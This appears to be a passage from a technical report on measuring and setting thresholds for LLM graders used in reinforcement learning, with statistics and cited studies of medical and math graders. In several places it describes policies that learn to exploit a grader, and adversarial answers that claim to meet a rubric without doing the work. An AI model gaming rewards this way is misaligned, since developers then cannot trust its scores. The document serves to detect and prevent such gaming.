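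All these intervals assume that the variants are independent, and often they aren't. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) treated an improvement in grading chemistry answers as only descriptive because each student's answer contributed several verdicts. A grader's errors can also be correlated across answers to the same question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 for a mathematics checker within groups of eight answers, though part of it may reflect question difficulty.

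If $m$ variants share each question and their results have correlation $\rho$, the sample is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent variants. Suppose the 150 policy errors came from only 30 questions, five from each, with a correlation of 0.53. They would be worth about 48 independent errors, and the interval around 22% would widen to between 13% and 36%. Taking one error from each of 150 questions avoids this for the same amount of labelling.

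### What the choice of rate means for training

Suppose, for simplicity, that the grader either rewards an answer or doesn't. Let $d$ be the share of the policy's answers that are flawed, $f$ the false-pass rate and $g$ the false-fail rate. Then the share of rewarded answers that are flawed is

$$\frac{d f}{d f + (1-d)(1-g)}$$

This is the same calculation as for the medical test in the invented example, with flawed answers in place of healthy people. If 60% of the policy's answers are flawed and the grader fails 5% of the good ones, then at a false-pass rate of 5%

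$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.05}{0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.95} \approx 7\%$$

of the rewarded answers are flawed. At 22%, the share is 26%. A developer who relied on the inserted errors would expect about one rewarded answer in 14 to be flawed, when the true figure is about one in four. The pooled rate would suggest 14%.

The share of rewarded answers that are flawed can also be much higher on hard questions than on average. When 90% of the policy's answers are flawed, a false-pass rate of 22% means about 68% of the rewarded answers are flawed. Even with a false-pass rate of 5%, the share is 32%. The developer should therefore do this calculation separately for easy and hard prompts, ideally with a false-pass rate measured on each.

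GRPO compares answers within a group, which makes hard questions riskier still. If all 16 answers in a group are flawed and the grader correctly gives them the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group. But if the grader passes each flawed answer independently with a probability of 22%, there is a 98% chance that at least one passes. At 5%, the chance is still 56%. When only some answers pass, training pushes the policy towards those answers. Correlated errors make such splits less common, because the grader more often passes or fails the whole group.

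With a rubric, the developer can apply the formula to verdicts on individual criteria instead of whole answers. Then $d$ is the share of criteria that the policy's answers fail, and the result is the share of credit that is undeserved. The developer can weight each verdict by its points.

### Pairing each variant with a harmless rewrite

Each flawed variant should come with its base answer and a harmless rewrite of that answer. The rewrite should change the same passage by about as much as the error did, and preferably come from the same person or model. For the 26.5% variant, the base answer might say that 18 of the 67 people who test positive have the disease. A harmless rewrite could say, "Of every 67 positive results, 49 are false, which leaves about a 27% chance of disease."

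The grader then judges the same criterion three times:

| Base answer | Harmless rewrite | Flawed variant | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Credit | No credit | The grader detected the error |
| Credit | Credit | Credit | False pass |
| Credit | No credit | No credit | The grader may only have reacted to the wording |
| No credit | No credit | No credit | The grader is too strict on this criterion |
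| Credit | No credit | Credit | False pass and false fail, perhaps from unstable verdicts |

In the invented suite, the grader withheld credit from 176 of the 200 expert errors, or 88%. Suppose it also withheld credit from the harmless rewrite in 30 of those cases. Then only 146 cases, or 73%, are good evidence that it can detect the errors. The false-pass rate is still 12%, but the policy will phrase its mistakes in many ways, and some of those 30 errors might pass if they were worded differently.

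Wording can greatly affect grading even when correctness is a matter of arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. They also report that rephrasing the answers of a policy trained against a process reward model erased 43% of the policy's gain in reward. A test suite without rewrites would miss both problems.

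An expert has to confirm that each rewrite is harmless. Readers might disagree, for example, about whether "roughly a quarter" can replace "about 27%" under the figure criterion. For a policy error, someone can rewrite the expert's repaired version.

### Using several generators and a separate test set

If one model inserts all the errors, its habits determine the result. Suppose four models wrote 100 of the inserted errors each, and the grader passed 2, 3, 4 and 11 of them. The overall rate is 5%, but the last model's rate is 11%, which is hard to attribute to chance. That model may write subtler errors, it may resemble the grader, or some of its "errors" may be correct. Reading the 11 variants should usually show which. Using several models also limits the damage from a technical fault like the token limit that ruined one model's answers in Ballı's study.

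The developer will probably use some of the suite to improve the grader, by rewording its instructions or giving it examples. The developer can't then use those variants to measure how good the grader is. Rao and Callison-Burch kept the two uses apart in their chemistry experiment. They took five graded examples from a training set and tested the grader on 819 separate verdicts. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong, so a developer who looked only at the corrected verdicts would have overestimated the improvement.

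Even choosing between finished prompts makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the 150 policy errors, and every prompt has a true false-pass rate of 22%. If their mistakes are independent, the best will show a rate of about 16% by luck. Real prompts share many mistakes, so the effect will usually be smaller, but measuring the winner on a fresh set of errors removes it. Errors should be split between the two sets by question, because variants of the same base answer are too similar to put in different sets.

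### Do suite scores predict training outcomes?

A large difference between graders can greatly affect the policies trained with them. Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical policies with two graders whose verdicts agreed with those of stronger models 82.9% and 92.1% of the time. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277. The other policy reached 0.319 and stayed near that score. A test before training would have picked the better grader here, but this comparison doesn't show whether the test would correctly rank graders that are closer in quality.

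Plesner and colleagues provide a more demanding comparison. They screened 52 language models as rubric graders, mostly cheap or openly available ones, and chose 12 to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Three frontier models supplied reference verdicts before training and scored the trained policies afterwards. The table shows six of the graders on a mixture of hard and easier medical tasks. The two error rates are approximate and follow from the accuracy, precision and recall in the paper:

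| Grader | Agreement with references | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Score of the trained 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 16% | 10% | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 84% | 20% | 10% | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 17% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 25% | 17% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 32% | 11% | 0.11 |
| LFM2 24B | 49% | 68% | 24% | 0.34 |
| *No training* | | | | 0.33 |

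The grader LFM2 24B had a Youden's index of only about 0.08, and the 8B policy learned almost nothing from it. Smaller policies did worse. The 1.7B policy's score fell from 0.29 to 0.03, and its answers shrank from about 800 tokens to about one. The screening identified this grader as a bad choice, but it was much less useful for the other graders. GPT oss 20B agreed with the references more often than Gemma 4 26B and had lower rates of both types of error, yet it produced a worse policy.

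Qwen3 8B is the most worrying case because training with it collapsed, even though its Youden's index was about 0.57, almost the same as Gemma 4 26B's 0.58. The failure was not limited to the 8B policy, which was grading itself. The 4B and 1.7B policies trained with this grader also ended up below their starting points. Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause. Qwen3 8B had a higher false-pass rate than Gemma 4 26B, which fits the idea that false passes do more harm than false fails, but one grader is very weak evidence.

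Some of the disorder in the table may be chance, since the researchers didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds and scored each medical policy on only 140 tasks. All three references agreed on 81.5% of verdicts, so some apparent grader errors may be reference errors. The references also couldn't reveal a flaw they shared with a training grader, because the same models judged both the graders and the policies. These rates describe answers sampled before training, and the study's suite contained no planted near misses. A better suite might predict the outcome more accurately, but this is untested.

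*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an earlier study of programming tasks by some of the same researchers, compared each grader's verdicts with unit tests on answers from the policy it was training. A 4-billion-parameter grader had lower precision than a 30-billion-parameter one, and Gupta and Joshi report that the policy trained with the smaller grader peaked at 0.704, against 0.871 with the larger. This doesn't establish that the grader's precision before training would have predicted the result, because a policy that learns to exploit a grader during training lowers the grader's measured precision.

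A suite also can't predict harm that comes from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked three frontier models to compare answers from the untrained medical policy and the policy trained by the stronger grader. The models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were shown the rubric, but chose the untrained policy on 78.4% when they weren't. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. A grader with no false passes under that rubric could still have rewarded those answers.

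### Setting a pass mark

Published results don't point to a single threshold for grader accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from *VerifyBench*, a benchmark for graders that compare answers with a reference. Graders with 81% accuracy or less left the policy worse than before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, however, two graders with 66% and 67% accuracy improved the 8B policy slightly. One possible reason is that a rubric score combines many verdicts (11 to 18 per task on average in their data), so some errors cancel out.

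Plesner and colleagues tried a simple rule of using the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy. They did this analysis after the training runs, so the 80% threshold is not a tested pass mark. On the mixed medical tasks, the rule achieved only 46% of the available improvement, the same as choosing the cheapest grader with no minimum accuracy. It would also exclude Grok 4.20 and Gemma 4 26B, whose policies had the two highest scores.

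A developer can instead start from how much undeserved reward would be tolerable. If at most a share $s$ of rewarded answers may be flawed, the highest acceptable false-pass rate is

$$f_{\max} = \frac{s\,(1-d)(1-g)}{d\,(1-s)}$$

If 60% of answers are flawed, the grader fails 5% of correct answers, and at most 10% of the answers it passes may be flawed, its false-pass rate must be no more than about 7%. To allow for chance, the upper end of the confidence interval should be below that figure, which means no more than four misses in 150 policy errors. The grader in the invented suite missed 33. Its false-pass rate on the inserted errors was 5%, so it would have seemed to meet the target if tested on those alone.

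The 10% limit is a judgement, and meeting it doesn't guarantee a good result. Gemma 4 26B would have failed by a wide margin, yet it trained one of the best policies. A limit on the overall rate alone is probably too strict for errors the policy can't learn to cause and too lenient for those it can. It is more sensible to treat a failure as a reason to investigate, and to apply a separate, stricter test to tricks the policy could easily learn. For example, the developer could write 60 answers that claim to meet the rubric without doing the work. If even a few pass, the grader's instructions need fixing before training, whatever the overall rate. In the audit by Yu and colleagues, irrelevant answers rarely passed but adversarial ones often did, which is why the two tests should stay separate.

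A grader that passes both tests should still have a short trial run. Careful testing costs little compared with grading a full run with a frontier model. At Plesner and colleagues' prices, grading 96,000 answers would cost about $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6, checking one criterion at a time, and about $43 with Gemma 4 26B, checking up to three at a time. Human labelling cost $10 per criterion in the agentic study described earlier, so the difference would pay for more than 1,200 labels at that rate.

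### Adding fresh errors during training

The policy's mistakes change during training, so the 22% measured at the start will go out of date. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. Also measuring them in between lets the developer stop a bad run. Every 100 steps or so, the developer can sample new answers to a fixed set of prompts, have experts label a random selection, and calculate the false-pass rate on the new errors.

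Small batches can reveal a big change but not a small one. If the grader passes 24 of 60 fresh errors, the rate is 40%, with an interval from 29% to 53%, which is clearly worse than 22%. A rise from 22% to 27% would be indistinguishable from chance with so few errors, though pooling several batches would help if the rate is fairly steady.

The original variants are worth rerunning with each new batch of errors. If the grader's false-pass rate rises on the new errors but stays the same on the old ones, the policy has changed. If it rises on both, the grader has probably changed, for example because the company hosting the model updated it or someone made a mistake in the prompt. New errors should go into a separate, dated part of the suite so that later graders can still be compared with earlier ones.
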